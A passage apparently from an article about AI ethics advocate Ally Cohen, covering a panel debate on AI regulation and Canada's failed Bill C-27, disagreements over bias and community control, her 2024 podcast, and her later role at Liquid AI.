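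She could have made a better argument, which is that a company that takes more care than its rivals may lose customers to them, but none is at a disadvantage if the law requires the same care of all. The law can also prevent harm to other people that would outweigh the company's losses from the delay. This works only if the law covers foreign companies selling in the same market, and it works best if the duties grow with the risk. Veillet suggested a possible line between AI that drafted answers about a company's internal policies for a person to check, which she was comfortable with, and AI that decided who got a job or a loan, which made her nervous.

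Canada's Parliament was then considering Bill C-27, which included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The government had tabled it in June 2022, according to *Nandita Sampath*, a page of blog posts from the Responsible AI Institute. Veillet expected the law in 2025 and said she would applaud anything that sped it up. But the bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill. Because a political crisis ended it, its failure is little evidence of whether Cohen was right to want such a law. It does show the weakness of relying on one, because companies that were waiting for a legal duty before spending the money could keep waiting.

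### Where Veillet differed

The two speakers agreed about most things. They differed most clearly at the end, when Keng asked whether there were any areas where AI should not be used. Veillet ruled nothing out in advance. She would have a diverse team review each proposal, keep people involved in the work, and reject the proposal if the team could not manage the risk. Cohen thought the first concern should be who makes that decision, and said the communities affected by the technology should make it.

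Under Veillet's approach, a company could consult widely and still overrule everyone it had consulted. Cohen's approach would give communities real power. It goes further than what she described in her interview on independent review, where the advocate only took part in the process. She didn't explain how a community would reach a decision, or what would happen if two communities disagreed. Someone would also have to decide who counted as affected, which for a tool like Infrared could include survivors, sex workers and people accused of trafficking.

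They also had different instincts about bias. Veillet said the aim was to "inject fairness", since some bias always remains, and suggested creating synthetic data for groups with too few real records. Cohen didn't challenge this, although in 2020 she had criticised Mila for basing its claims about COVI on simulated data. The same problem arises here, because if a company has records of only a few women in senior posts, the artificial records it adds will reflect its guesses about what such women are like.

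### Later podcasts and Liquid AI

In 2024 Cohen hosted a podcast, *The World We Are Building*, in which she and Kurzwelly set out to draw attention to people usually left out of AI coverage, such as data labellers, activists and designers. The host goes by Ally Cohen and is almost certainly the same person, since the show notes link to Biasly and the guests include its engineer Carolyne Pelletier. The last episodes she listed ran from October to December 2024.

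The podcast returned to several of her themes from the panel. One guest, Krystal Kauffman, had worked on Mechanical Turk and campaigned for its workers. Her episode opened with a short science fiction story in which data labellers organise a protest and win better pay and recognition. In another story, a young woman in Manitoba licenses her personal data to AI companies in return for ongoing payment and information about how they use it. That is one possible answer to Cohen's complaint about consent and compensation, but the woman can bargain because her data are unusual. Most people's writing is a tiny and replaceable part of a model's training data, so a company could refuse their terms and lose almost nothing.

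Guests also covered subjects that Cohen had barely touched on in 2023. In Cohen's episodes with Lynnsey Chartrand and Dane Malenfant, they discussed bringing Indigenous people into AI and building the value of reciprocity into AI systems. Khaoula Chehbouni, a researcher on bias in language models, criticised prominent AI safety research as superficial. Inviting these guests does not show that Cohen shared their opinions.

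Cohen was a guest on the *AI with Sach* episode *AI for Humanity*, released on 25 November 2024. The 28-minute episode covered wider access to AI education for marginalised communities and ways to measure the real-world effects of AI projects. She was still introduced as a senior project manager at Mila.

By autumn 2025 Cohen had moved to Liquid AI. She appeared as its chief of staff on *Kakehashi Conversations*, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's podcast for people who had taken part in an exchange programme with Japan. The episode is undated, but the foundation lists it between others from September and October of that year. Cohen and another former participant discussed AI literacy, access to essential services and Canada's part in promoting ethical AI.

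In 2023, Cohen warned that anything people typed into a chatbot might become training data. Liquid AI makes general-purpose models that are efficient enough to run on many kinds of device. A model that runs entirely on someone's own phone does not have to send their words to a company, though this does not help the writers whose work trained it.
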